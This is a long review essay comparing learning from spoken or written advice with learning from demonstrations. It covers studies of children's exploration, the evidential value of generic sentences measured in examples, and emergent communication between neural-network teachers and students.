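These studies show that people can keep believing a spoken or written claim despite a good deal of contrary evidence. They don't show that beliefs formed from words are harder to correct than beliefs formed from demonstrations, because none of the studies included a misleading demonstration. Someone who watched a trusted teacher repeatedly choose the worse character might be just as slow to change their mind.

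### When good advice goes out of date

Related studies start with accurate advice and then change the payoffs. In one task, participants see a sample such as "TTT" above three alternatives, "TT%", "T%%" and "%%%". At first, choosing the alternative most like the sample earns points. Later, without warning, only the least similar one does. Some participants are told how to earn points before they begin, while others find out by trial and error. Psychologists call it the rule-based insensitivity effect when the instructed group is slower to adapt to the change.

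*The rule-based insensitivity effect* (Kissi, Harte and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 studies selected from 1,464 records. Twenty addressed whether healthy adults show the effect, and 11 of those had a comparison group without instructions. In all 11, the instructed participants stuck more closely to the old behaviour than the uninstructed participants did.

If the direction of each result were a coin toss, the chance of all 11 coming out this way would be 1 in 2,048. That figure overstates the evidence, because the review covered only published articles and journals tend to favour positive results. Kissi and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because none of the studies checked whether people in the comparison group had worked out a similar rule and were following it too.

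This objection matters a lot if the question is whether following a rule makes people rigid, but less if we are comparing hearing a rule with discovering it, since people who had discovered it would still have adapted better. They may have done so because trial and error gave them experience of the other options. Someone who has known the right answer from the start may never have tried "%%%" and so has little chance of noticing when it starts to work.

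### Does teaching stop learners from exploring?

Children also explore less after an adult has taught them something. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed mirror image.

In the taught group, an adult said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice. For a second group, she did the same but then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third group, she pretended to discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then left each child to play.

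| Group | Time playing | Kinds of action | Share of time on squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught, then interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children were reasonable. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything it does, so if she shows only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. Listeners reason the same way when they hear that someone ate "some of the cookies" and conclude that a few are left.

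Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something besides squeak, and that a teacher who knew of another function would show it 80% of the time. After a lesson that covers only the squeak, the chance of another function falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. If the adult found the squeak by accident, the child learns nothing about other functions from her silence, and the chance stays at 50%. If a teacher is interrupted, her silence is only weak evidence, because she might have been about to show more.

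A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested whether children would draw the same conclusion from watching the adult teach another child as from being taught directly, but not from watching her teach their parent. The reasoning was that another child presumably needs the same lesson as they do. On average, children found 0.50 other functions after direct teaching and 0.75 after watching another child's lesson, compared with 1.31 after watching a parent's lesson and 1.00 after seeing the adult squeak the toy for her own amusement. Children may have paid less attention to their parents' lessons, but Bonawitz and colleagues point out that they learned the squeak equally well.

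The experiments provide little evidence about words versus actions, because every child outside the no-demonstration group saw someone make the toy squeak. Those demonstrations differed in whether the adult seemed to be teaching. Learners should draw the same inference whenever they think a knowledgeable teacher has finished, whether the lesson is a demonstration or a chat message about pink circles.

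Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, separated the teacher's comment from the demonstration. They tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a new toy with four functions. Some children saw an adult demonstrate a function and heard "This is how this toy can be played with!" Others found a function themselves and then heard the same sentence.

Among children who heard the comment, those who had seen the demonstration later tried 4.44 kinds of action on average, while those who had made the discovery themselves tried 5.75. Among children who didn't hear it, the averages were 6.16 after a demonstration and 6.09 after a discovery. Both groups that heard the comment spent just over half of their time on the function it referred to, so it directed their attention, but it reduced the variety of their play mainly when it came with a demonstration. Children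 who got both the comment and the demonstration also found fewer other functions (0.72 against 1.03 to 1.34 in the other groups), but this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function, which probably left those groups with keener explorers. This could explain part of the gap between the children who discovered a function and those who saw a demonstration, but it can't explain the gap between the two demonstration groups, where the researchers replaced only five children for being passive.

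A teacher's wording can also encourage or discourage experimentation. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* (2017) suggests that verbal teaching may, by default, produce the most faithful copying and the least experimentation, but notes that teachers can use language to change this. Children are more likely to copy a pointless step after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". Laura Schulz, who worked on the pipe-toy study, recommends in MIT News' *Don't show, don't tell?* that teachers mention that there may be more to learn, which is hard to convey by demonstration without speech.

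### Combining advice with experience

Outside the laboratory, learners usually have both advice and some experience of their own. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) studied this combination in 120 people, who each played five of ten simple video games. Players had to discover the rules by playing, and some could also read a message from an earlier player. Messages from other people cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. The messages helped least in games that mainly required quick reactions.

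Colas and colleagues also built a simulated player that treats a message as one more piece of evidence. For a possible set of game rules T, experience E and message L, it calculates:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The first term on the right is how well the rules predict what the player has seen. A language model estimates the second, which is how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write that message. The third is how plausible the rules were at the start, when shorter sets of rules are treated as more plausible. The simulated player also learned faster with advice from people.

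In principle, this formula lets experience correct bad advice very quickly. Suppose a player thinks green blocks are as likely to be deadly as harmless, and someone who believes they are deadly is nine times as likely to warn about them as someone who believes they are harmless. A warning raises the player's probability that the blocks are deadly to 90%, but touching one safely would lower it almost to zero.

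About 11% of the messages from human players contained errors, and one wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. Both the person and the simulated player who received it avoided green blocks completely for the first three rounds, during which other players touched them five times on average. This is only one message, but it is plausible that a false warning can go uncorrected because players who believe it never touch the blocks and so never learn that they are safe. Tardiff and colleagues' participants kept trying the character that the false advice recommended, so they at least received evidence against it.

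Learners can also track how reliable an adviser is. *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) models this with two parallel estimates, one of how often the advice is right and one of how often a card wins, which the learner combines using a weight. Reliability is easier to judge from a stream of advice than from a single sentence at the start, which is all that Tardiff and colleagues' participants received.

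Accurate advice can narrow a learner's search too. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten simulated players, each of which played briefly and then wrote a message for the next. Performance generally rose along the chain, but in two games it sometimes fell. In one of these games, players could succeed either by attacking the enemy or by retaking damaged bases. Messages described only one of these strategies, which could steer later players away from the other.

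## How many examples is one sentence worth?

Colas and colleagues' simulated player treats a message and its own experience as two sources of evidence about the same rules. If people learn this way too, one sentence should be worth the number of examples a learner would have to see to become as confident as the sentence makes them.

In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum (2020) measured this rate for *generics*, which are sentences about a kind that don't state a quantity, such as "feps have white wings". Participants imagined working on a newly discovered planet, where another scientist introduced them to a white-winged bird called a fep, a black-centred flower called a dax and a squeaking object called a blicket. Participants then used a slider from 0% to 100% to answer questions such as how likely another fep was to have white wings.

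Each participant belonged to one of ten groups. One group read only the generics. Eight groups saw one, two, three or four identical examples of each kind, which the scientist either showed on purpose or came across by accident. In the deliberate version, he said "I have something to show you" and a cursor pointed to the wing. In the accidental version, a blanket disappeared to reveal the bird and he said "Oh, look at that!" The tenth group got the generic and one deliberate example.

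### One example falls short

Tessler and colleagues analysed the answers of 347 people who passed the attention and memory checks. They compared each group with the generic group using a *Bayes factor*, which here is the probability of the data if both groups' answers follow the same distribution, divided by their probability if the groups follow different ones. Values well above 1 suggest the examples were worth as much as the generic, and values well below 1 suggest they weren't. The table includes a second experiment, in which the scientist also named the property as he showed it.

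| What the group saw | Property not named | Property named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accidental example | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 2 accidental examples | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 3 accidental examples | 33 | 8,100 |
| 4 accidental examples | 2.1 | 1,900 |
| 1 deliberate example | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 2 deliberate examples | 2.8 | 730 |
| 3 deliberate examples | 120 | 1,500 |
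| 4 deliberate examples | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Generic and 1 deliberate example | 98 | not tested |

In the first experiment, a generic sentence was clearly worth more than one example, even a deliberate one. The result for two deliberate examples was inconclusive, and three or four were worth about as much as the generic sentence.

The results for accidental examples are harder to interpret. A Bayes factor of 33 would normally count as strong support for a match, but a fourth example lowered it to 2.1 for no obvious reason. Tessler and colleagues conclude that accidental examples never convincingly equalled a generic in this experiment.

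Three examples and four both matched one generic sentence, probably because each new example changes people's answers less than the one before, and groups of about 35 people are too small to reveal such small differences. The experiment is therefore better at showing that a generic is worth more than one example than at showing exactly how many.

Participants were also split, which the averages do not show. After one example, many people answered 50%, as if they had learned nothing, while others gave answers between 60% and 90%. This split persisted after two accidental examples but not after two deliberate ones. Part of the generic's advantage over a single example therefore came from people who barely generalised from it.

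### Knowing which property matters

Someone who hears a generic knows which property to think about, whereas someone looking at a fep may not notice its wings. The first experiment provides some evidence that this matters. Participants generalised most from the blicket, whose squeak is hard to miss, and least from the bird. The difference appeared mainly after one to three accidental examples.

This is why the scientist in the second experiment named the property as he showed the bird, saying "white wings", for instance. Tessler and colleagues analysed data from 339 new participants. The differences between the bird, the flower and the object largely disappeared, and one generic sentence was now worth only about two deliberate examples or three accidental ones. Naming the property therefore explains some of the generic's advantage, but one example still conveyed much less than one generic.

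The true rate could be higher than the second experiment suggests, because someone who says "This is a fep" and then "White wings" has come close to saying that feps have white wings. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to name a kind and a property together without conveying a generic. They also reused the generic group from the first experiment, which had read the sentences without pictures or sounds, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

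### Why the theory predicted a rate of one

These results were a surprise because a leading theory implied that one generic should be worth exactly one example. The theory, from Tessler and Goodman's *The Language of Generalization* (2019), starts with ordinary quantifiers. "Most feps have white wings" is true if the *prevalence* of white wings, the proportion of feps that have them, is above 50%, and "Some feps have white wings" is true if it is above 0%. Under the theory, a generic also requires the prevalence to be above a threshold, but the listener doesn't know its value.

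The equivalence with one example follows in four steps:

1. Call the prevalence p and the threshold θ, both between 0 and 1. The generic is true if p > θ.
2. Assume that every threshold is equally likely. The probability that the threshold lies below p is then p itself. If 80% of feps have white wings, for example, the sentence is true for 80% of the possible thresholds.
3. A listener who hears the generic multiplies the initial probability of each prevalence, P(p), by the probability that the sentence is true: P(p | generic) ∝ p × P(p).
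4. A learner who sees one randomly chosen fep with white wings multiplies P(p) by the probability of seeing this, which is also p: P(p | one example) ∝ p × P(p).

The two results are the same whatever the learner believed beforehand. The theory can also include pragmatic reasoning, which strengthens a generic much as a teacher's deliberate choice strengthens an example. Tessler and colleagues therefore tested the prediction that a generic is worth one deliberately chosen example.

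If the learner initially considers every prevalence equally likely, the expected prevalence after n positive examples is (n + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one example, 3/4 after two, 4/5 after three and 5/6 after four. A generic should move the listener to 2/3, the same as one example, but its effect matched that of seeing two to four examples.

The mismatch could mean that the theory underestimates what people learn from a generic, or that the formula overestimates what they learn from one example. Those who answered 50% after seeing one fep weren't following the formula, which would have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%.

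Tessler and colleagues propose changing the theory of generics so that high thresholds are more likely than low ones. For example, if the probability density of the threshold θ is 2θ instead of constant, the threshold lies below p with probability p². Two positive examples also have probability p², so the generic would be worth exactly two examples. A density of 3θ² would make it worth three.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that listeners expect high thresholds because they reason about the speaker. With a very low threshold, the sentence would convey almost no information, so a speaker who bothers to say it probably has a higher threshold in mind. Listeners could then apply this expectation to the next generic they hear.

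This works only if the pragmatic reasoning is strong enough. Someone who considered only the truth of the sentence would shift towards low thresholds, because these make it true in more cases. If they started from uniform beliefs, their average threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Pragmatic reasoning has to outweigh this shift, and Tessler and colleagues leave the proof to future work.

The same arithmetic may explain an apparent contradiction in the first experiment. Tessler and colleagues report that a generic with one deliberate example led to stronger generalisations than the generic alone, yet their Bayes factor of 98 is evidence for no difference. If a generic is worth three examples, adding a fourth should raise the expected prevalence only from 80% to 83%. The comparison could miss a real effect that small.

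### Fifty examples and a conversation

A teacher can usually say more than one sentence. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, a conversation was worth nearly as much as 50 labelled pictures. Students who had only chatted with a teacher were almost as accurate as the teacher, who had seen the pictures.

We can't conclude from this that a conversation replaces 50 examples in general, because all the teachers saw all 50 pictures and we don't know how many they needed. For a rule such as "bugs without wings", a handful may have been enough.

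Each of the five types of rule appeared twice in each of five kinds of creature: flowers, bugs, birds, fish and trees. Of the 3,223 chat messages, 2,763 were about the concept, and Chopra and colleagues sorted these by the kind of language they contained. The table shows how many were generics, such as "they have saber teeth", or contained quantifiers, such as "some will have wings".

| Type of rule | Generics | Quantifiers |
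|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 35% | 21% |
| A and B | 34% | 22% |
| A or B | 21% | 26% |
| "And" nested in "or", or the reverse | 24–31% | 21–22% |

Together, generics and quantifiers made up about half of the messages about the concept. Quantifiers were more common than generics only for "A or B" rules. This may be because a flower can belong to such a category by having either purple petals or thorns, so "some have thorns" is a more natural description than "they have thorns".

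Teachers could also list individual creatures they had seen, report proportions ("75% of what I clicked on was a zorb") or tell the student what to click. Chopra and colleagues take the results as initial support for the idea that human knowledge accumulates because generics and quantifiers convey generalisations directly. But counting the messages shows only what teachers preferred to say. To test whether generics caused the learning, researchers would have to compare students whose teachers could use them with students whose teachers couldn't.

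Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes through conversation, but they agreed with their teachers more closely on concepts that the teachers found easy (r = −.75 between teachers' accuracy and the number of disagreements). Teachers who were unsure of a rule may have explained it less clearly.

Learning through conversation also took 57 seconds less on average than learning from the pictures, with a 95% interval of 42 to 75 seconds. This comparison probably overstates language's advantage. Teachers had to click on all 50 creatures, even after they had worked out the rule. The conversation time included only the typing of relevant messages, from the first keystroke to pressing send, so it left out time spent reading or thinking before typing. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge the problem with clicking and call for further study.

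### What listeners already expect

A generic can be true of almost every member of a kind or of very few. "Dogs bark" suggests that nearly all dogs do, while "mosquitos carry malaria" is acceptable though only a tiny fraction do. Tessler and Goodman attribute this difference to what listeners expect before they hear the sentence.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that no members of an unfamiliar species lay eggs and a 30% chance that half of them, the females, do. Hearing that the species lays eggs rules out the first possibility, so the listener concludes that half the members lay eggs. One example of an egg-laying member would do the same. By contrast, "robins are female" conveys nothing new, because the listener already knows that about half the members of most species are female. In Tessler and Goodman's model, a speaker chooses a generic when it would bring the listener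 closer to the truth than silence would, which is why "robins lay eggs" sounds right and "robins are female" sounds odd.

Prior expectations also affect how many examples a given level of confidence is worth. In experiments by Cella, Marchak and colleagues (*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, 2022), adults read generics about invented animals or groups of people and estimated what percentage of members had the property. In a set of sentences of similar length, the average estimate was 92% for neutral properties, such as hiding underground, and 85% for dangerous ones, such as carrying a deadly virus (reported in the paper's supplement).

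With uniform expectations, it would take about 11 positive examples to raise the expected prevalence to 92%. But people may expect most properties to be either nearly universal in a kind or nearly absent. The expected prevalence after n positive examples is (n + a)/(n + 2a), where a = 1 gives uniform expectations and smaller values put more weight near 0% and 100%. If a is 0.2, two examples are enough to reach 92%. So a high estimate after a generic doesn't by itself show how many examples the generic is worth. To find out, researchers have to measure how people respond to examples of the same property, as Tessler and colleagues did.

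The lower estimates for dangerous properties fit the threshold theory, because people already expect such properties to be rare. The lower estimates also count against a rival theory by Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz, which implied that frightening properties seem more typical of a kind, so people should give higher estimates for them.

Cella and colleagues' comparison between animals and people fits the threshold theory less well. In a supplementary study, 74 adults imagined meeting three members of an invented kind that all had some property, such as burying their leftover food. They generalised more when the kind was an animal than when it was a group of people. But when other participants read generics about the same properties, their estimates didn't differ significantly between animals and people. So one generic seemed to be worth more examples when it was about people.

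The threshold theory can't easily explain this, because lower expectations about human groups should weaken the effect of both generics and examples. But a weaker effect of generics may have been hard to detect, since estimates after generics were already close to the top of the scale.

### Speakers need less evidence than listeners infer

The number of examples a sentence is worth depends on what the listener learns from it, which can be more than the speaker knows. Cella and colleagues gave some participants a statistic, such as "30% of morseths have silver fur", and asked whether the generic sentence "Morseths have silver fur" was true. People accepted such generics at much lower prevalences than other participants inferred from the same sentences. In an earlier study that they replicated, the average prevalence was about 70% for the generics people accepted and 95% for what people inferred.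 A speaker who has seen silver fur on a minority of morseths could therefore convince a listener that nearly all of them have it.

The gap appeared for both animals and people, but not in every sample. Cella and colleagues report that it wasn't statistically significant among 101 crowd workers who lacked the recruitment site's top rating. They replaced these participants to keep recruitment consistent across the studies.

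Researchers still disagree about what makes people accept a generic. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, showed 175 students how common a property was in two groups of aliens and asked whether a generic about one group was justified. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.40 when about 75% of that group had the property, −0.16 at about 50% and −1.31 at about 25%. Prevalence in that group explained 66% of the variation in ratings. Four formulas that compared the two groups each explained 7% or less, but the groups never differed by more than about 20 percentage points, which limited how much the formulas could explain.

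Danger had only a small effect in that study, and only when about half of the group had the property. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) also found an effect of danger in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated it.

Rothermund and Deutsch (2025), in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, found that the order of learning matters too. In three preregistered experiments, participants learned about two invented kinds, one after the other. They were more willing to accept a generic about a property that only one kind had, but only if they had learned about that kind second. Rothermund and Deutsch argue that people notice what is distinctive about a new kind by comparing it with kinds they already know. The threshold theory doesn't obviously explain this effect. The experiments measured which generics people accept, so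 it is an open question whether the order of learning also changes how much people learn from a generic.

### Learning about properties nobody mentioned

Tessler and colleagues asked only about the property the generic mentioned, but generics also affect what people expect of a kind as a whole. Zhang, Leslie and colleagues tested this in *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements* (2025), with 284 adults and an invented group of people called Zarpies. Two groups of participants watched a video with 16 pictures of Zarpies. One heard generics, such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers", and the other heard statements about individuals, such as "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers". A third group saw no video.

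All participants then imagined a Zarpie doing something new, such as painting their hands yellow, and estimated how many Zarpies did it. Estimates were higher after generics than without a video. People who had seen 16 examples along with sentences about individuals gave lower estimates than people who had seen no video, so they generalised less to new properties.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a model in which the listener estimates how much the members of a kind have in common. Hearing 16 generics suggests that they have a lot in common, just as 16 heads in a row suggest that a coin is biased towards heads. Taken literally, a sentence about one Zarpie gives no information about the others. But a pragmatic listener asks why the speaker didn't use the generic and concludes that the property probably isn't typical of Zarpies. If many properties aren't typical, Zarpies probably don't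 have much in common.

Part of the effect may have come from the titles of the picture books in the videos, "All About Zarpies" and "Look at this Zarpie!" Zhang and colleagues say they found a similar pattern in ongoing work without book covers. If the result holds, counting how many examples match a generic sentence for one property understates what the sentence teaches about the kind, and the value of an example depends on what the teacher says while showing it.

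### When the listener doubts the speaker

A sentence is only useful as evidence if the speaker knows what they are talking about. Suppose a generic from a reliable speaker is worth three examples, so that it moves a listener with uniform expectations from 50% to 80%. A listener who thinks there is an even chance the speaker was guessing would expect (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%, slightly less than the 67% they would reach by seeing one example.

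*Generics in science communication* reports that readers thought scientific conclusions applied more broadly when stated as generics than when stated in the past tense, but found the generics less credible. A speaker who uses a generic may therefore convey a broader claim but be less likely to be believed.

Listeners can also revise their trust in a speaker when they see examples for themselves. Tessler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tamar Kushnir and Susan Gelman in which people heard a generic such as "Blickets squeak" and then saw, for instance, only two out of ten blickets squeak. A listener who started with uniform expectations and heard no generic would expect 25% of blickets to squeak after seeing those ten. If the generic counts as one more positive example, the figure is 31%, and if it counts as three, it is 40%. But a listener who decides that the speaker was unreliable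 can ignore the sentence and return to 25%.

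## Would telling still win without an existing language?

In every comparison of words and actions so far, the teacher and learner already shared a language, while demonstrators had no comparable set of agreed signals. So the advantage of telling may come from English rather than from symbols in general.

People soon connect any new signal to concepts they can already name. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) therefore used neural networks instead of people in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*. The networks began with no shared code.

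### Inventing a code

The game resembles the mushroom game. The teacher network is given the value of every colour and shape. The student network is shown three coloured shapes and has to pick the most valuable one. The teacher isn't shown those three objects, so it has to prepare the student for any three. The smallest version has three colours, worth 6, 0 and −6 in some order, and three shapes, worth 3, 0 and −3 in some order. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

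Some teachers used language, which here means a string of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 80. The tokens had no meaning at the start. Other teachers used demonstrations. They played every possible screen for the current reward assignment and chose a few plays, usually two, to show the student.

Each pair of networks trained together:

1. The teacher receives a reward assignment and sends a message or a set of demonstrations.
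2. The student picks one of three objects, and its value is the reward for both networks.
3. The training software calculates how small changes to either network would have raised the reward, and adjusts both. The calculation runs back through the message, so the teacher's settings change in the direction that would have helped this particular student.

A pair played 128,000 games this way. Yu and colleagues then tested it on reward assignments that had not come up in those games, normally 20% of all possible assignments. A score of 0 means the student did no better than picking at random, and 1 means it always picked the best object.

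By the time of the test, then, each pair already shared a code. The simulation removes the conventions that people inherit, but it compares two finished ways of communicating rather than the first attempts of two strangers. The networks also received colour and shape as ready-made features, so they never had to discover which properties might matter.

### Demonstration wins only the smallest game

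With four values per feature, students did better when the teacher chose the demonstrations than when the software drew them at random. Language and chosen demonstrations worked about equally well when messages were short and demonstrations few. Students improved with longer messages up to about ten tokens but gained little from more than two chosen demonstrations, so language eventually worked better.

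Yu and colleagues then fixed the limits at ten tokens and two demonstrations and varied the number of colours and shapes. Demonstration did better with three of each, and language did better with four, five and six. From four upward, language scores stayed fairly level, with a small drop at six, while demonstration scores kept falling. This agrees with the human finding that language's advantage grows with complexity, although here the added complexity is only that there are more colours and shapes to convey, and an object's value is still a simple sum.

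Demonstration may have won in the smallest game because the language pairs had too few reward assignments to train on, rather than because the lessons were easy. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 assignments, which left about 29 for training and 7 for the test. The language pairs did as well as the demonstration pairs on the assignments they had trained on but worse on the new ones, so they had overfitted. A demonstration shows the student real objects and a real choice, but a token gets its meaning only from training, and 29 assignments may be too few to establish that meaning.

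The training method could have made this worse. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) split the error in games of this type into the part due to ambiguous messages and the part due to the listener falling short of the best possible reading of them. They found that a speaker and listener who train together tend to agree on the training examples without agreeing on new ones. When the researchers limited this problem, the codes became more structured and generalised better. Language might therefore have succeeded in the smallest game with a different training method.

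### Counting messages and demonstrations

Ten tokens can form about 10¹⁹ possible messages, far more than there are pairs of demonstrations. The comparison is unfair by that count, but the relevant question is whether each channel could carry enough information for the task.

| Values per feature | Reward assignments | Possible demonstrations | Pairs of demonstrations | Assignments left after two good demonstrations |
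|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 84 | 3,486 | 1 |
| 4 | 576 | 560 | 156,520 | 16 |
| 5 | 14,400 | 2,300 | 2,643,850 | 400 |
| 6 | 518,400 | 7,140 | 25,486,230 | 14,400 |

With n values per feature, there are n! ways to assign rewards to the colours and n! ways to assign them to the shapes. The largest game has n = 6, which gives 6! × 6! = 518,400 reward assignments. A demonstration is a choice from three of the n² objects, and even in this game there are about 49 pairs of demonstrations for every reward assignment. A teacher and student could in principle agree that each pair of screens stands for one assignment, so a shortage of distinct demonstrations doesn't explain why demonstration got worse.

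Such a scheme would treat demonstrations as arbitrary labels, whereas the last column shows the results when the student takes them at face value. Suppose the teacher picks a red circle over a red square and a blue circle. Red must be worth more than blue, and circles more than squares. If the teacher then picks a blue square over a blue triangle and a green square, blue must be worth more than green, and squares more than triangles. In the smallest game, which has three values per feature, the student now knows the full order of colours and shapes, and therefore every reward. The same two demonstrations leave 14,400 possibilities in the largest game, which has six values per feature.

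This is probably not the whole explanation, because extra demonstrations don't seem to solve the problem. Yu and colleagues report that demonstration still declined, and language stayed fairly flat, when they varied the length of the messages and the number of demonstrations. They suggest this happens because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good". With six values per feature, a teacher has to learn to select from 7,140 demonstrations, while the vocabulary stays at 80 tokens.

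Two codes can have the same capacity and still differ in how hard they are to learn. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) compared several codes for the same 32 objects. In the orderly code, one symbol always gave the shape and another the colour. The others were versions of it that scrambled which message went with which object. Every code had a distinct message for each object, but new listeners learned the orderly one much faster.

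### How two messages can be enough

In their last experiment, Yu and colleagues cut the share of reward assignments that the networks trained on from 70% to 5%. Students that learned from demonstrations got worse, with a sharp drop at around 20%, and at 5% they did no better than chance. Students that learned from language also got worse but stayed well above chance.

Yu and colleagues describe this as lowering the teacher's competence. But both networks train on the same games, so the student had less varied practice too. Demonstration fell to chance either because the student never learned to read demonstrations of unfamiliar assignments, or because the poorly trained teacher was making bad choices and showing them. A lack of information can't explain the drop, since even one correct choice carries some information about which features are better.

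In the run that Yu and colleagues examined at 5%, the language teacher used only two different messages, so it could convey at most one yes-or-no fact about the rewards. Even one such fact can help a lot in this game.

Suppose there are four colours worth 6, 2, −2 and −6 and four shapes worth 3, 1, −1 and −3. One message means that red and blue together are worth more than green and purple, and the other means the opposite, with ties split evenly between the two messages. After hearing the first message, the student can expect red and blue objects to be worth 2 on average and green and purple ones −2. Nine in ten screens contain at least one red or blue object. A student who picks one whenever possible earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points on average. Random picks earn 0 and perfect picks about 4.6, so the score is about 0.35.

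Yu and colleagues think that their networks' messages had meanings of this sort. Their evidence comes from a different teacher, trained on 80% of the assignments. For each of two messages, they averaged the reward of each colour and shape over the test assignments for which the teacher sent it. Red and blue had higher averages for the first message, but these were only 0.14 and 0.20 on a scale from −6 to 6. A message that reliably identified the better pair of colours would give averages of 2. Chance alone would typically shift a colour's average by about 0.4, even if the teacher had sent a message for all of the 115 or so test assignments. The second message looks more meaningful, with averages of 0.81 for pentagons and −1.13 for triangles on a scale from −3 to 3. The small number of messages proves that they were coarse, but their meaning is much less clear.

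Networks tend to send no more information than the task requires. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues had one network help another recover an eight-digit binary number. When the second network already had some of the digits, the messages carried little more than the missing ones. This could explain why a teacher would leave out exact rewards when a ranking is enough. It can't fully explain why a teacher would use only two different messages, because perfect play requires far more than one yes-or-no fact. Too little training is a more likely reason.

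### Learning without access to the other's errors

No human teacher receives a calculation of how each word should change to suit the student's brain. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, tested how much such a calculation helps. One network, the writer, saw worked examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid and wrote eight symbols. Another, the reader, saw only the symbols and a new grid, and had to apply the rule. In one condition the writer received a calculation, based on the reader's errors, of how to change its symbols, as in the simulations by Yu and colleagues. In the other it learned only from how well the reader had done.

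Both methods produced working codes. On new three-step rules, the reader got the whole grid right 19.1% of the time with error-based training and 15.8% with reward alone. But the reward code was cruder. When Capone trained the networks on 239 families of rules, a decoder could identify the right family from the message 42% of the time with the error-based code and 9% with the reward code, which had only about 50 messages for all 239 families. Doubling the message length made almost no difference and quadrupling the vocabulary didn't help, so the size of the channel was again not what limited the code.

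Reward training could also fail. When the writer was trained on rules of one, two and three steps from the start, it drifted towards sending the same message whatever the examples, and success on new rules fell to 2.3%. Starting with one-step rules prevented this, as did a training term that favoured messages that varied with the examples. Yu and colleagues' simulations may therefore have made language look easier to invent than it would be for learners who find out only whether they succeeded. However, their demonstration teachers had the same help, and Capone did not test demonstrations, so we don't know which method would lose more without it.

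A code that works for one pair is also not yet a shared language. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten networks to pick out photographs of faces using single symbols. When half of the networks only spoke and half only listened, they succeeded 89% of the time because listeners had learned each speaker's private code, but two speakers describing the same scene chose the same symbol only 14% of the time. When every network both spoke and listened, and also learned to imitate others, success rose to 97% and agreement on symbols to 83%.

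In a separate test with colours, a newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the least uniform codes and fewer than 5,000 for the most uniform. Each student in the 2023 simulations had helped to shape its teacher's code, so none was a newcomer. A newcomer could probably make some sense of a demonstration straight away, but would at first understand none of the tokens.

Ready-made meanings don't guarantee that telling wins, either. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2023), in *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language*, taught a simulated robot to stack cubes, using instructions that the agents did not have to invent. When teachers and learners reasoned about each other's goals, demonstrations alone scored 35.7 for learning efficiency and instructions alone scored 30.6. Demonstrations followed by instructions, the order that Sumers and colleagues had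 proposed after their 2020 robot game, scored 36.2, only slightly more than demonstrations alone. The reverse order scored 34.2.

### People without words

Experiments with networks can show that telling doesn't need English to have an advantage, but not how large the advantage would be in people, who bring concepts, habits of pointing and guesses about each other's intentions to the task. The codes networks develop are also odd in that they repeat symbols heavily even when a large vocabulary is available, as *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) found.

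People can know a rule without having words for it. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both could still work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. According to Capone, they also conveyed such rules to others by gesture or drawing.

*Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, by Cheng, Kuo and colleagues, is the nearest human counterpart to the simulations. Thirteen pairs of people played a computer game in which they could communicate only by driving little cars around a map. The teacher had to convey rules such as "Touch all objects that are small" for the student to follow on new maps.

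Teachers began by showing, pointing out the right objects by driving up to them and touching them. They next used signs that resembled their meaning, such as tracing a square. Arbitrary symbols, such as turning in a circle to mean "wrong", became established last. Students came to understand only 28% of these symbols, compared with 68% of the pointing signs and 81% of the signs that resembled their meaning.

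Teachers turned to invented signs mostly when touching objects left the rule unclear, for example when every object on the map fitted it. On such maps, 77% of new signs were not pointing signs, compared with 47% on ordinary maps. Pairs with more non-pointing signs also tended to score higher (a correlation of .71), while the number of pointing signs was much more weakly correlated with score (.29).

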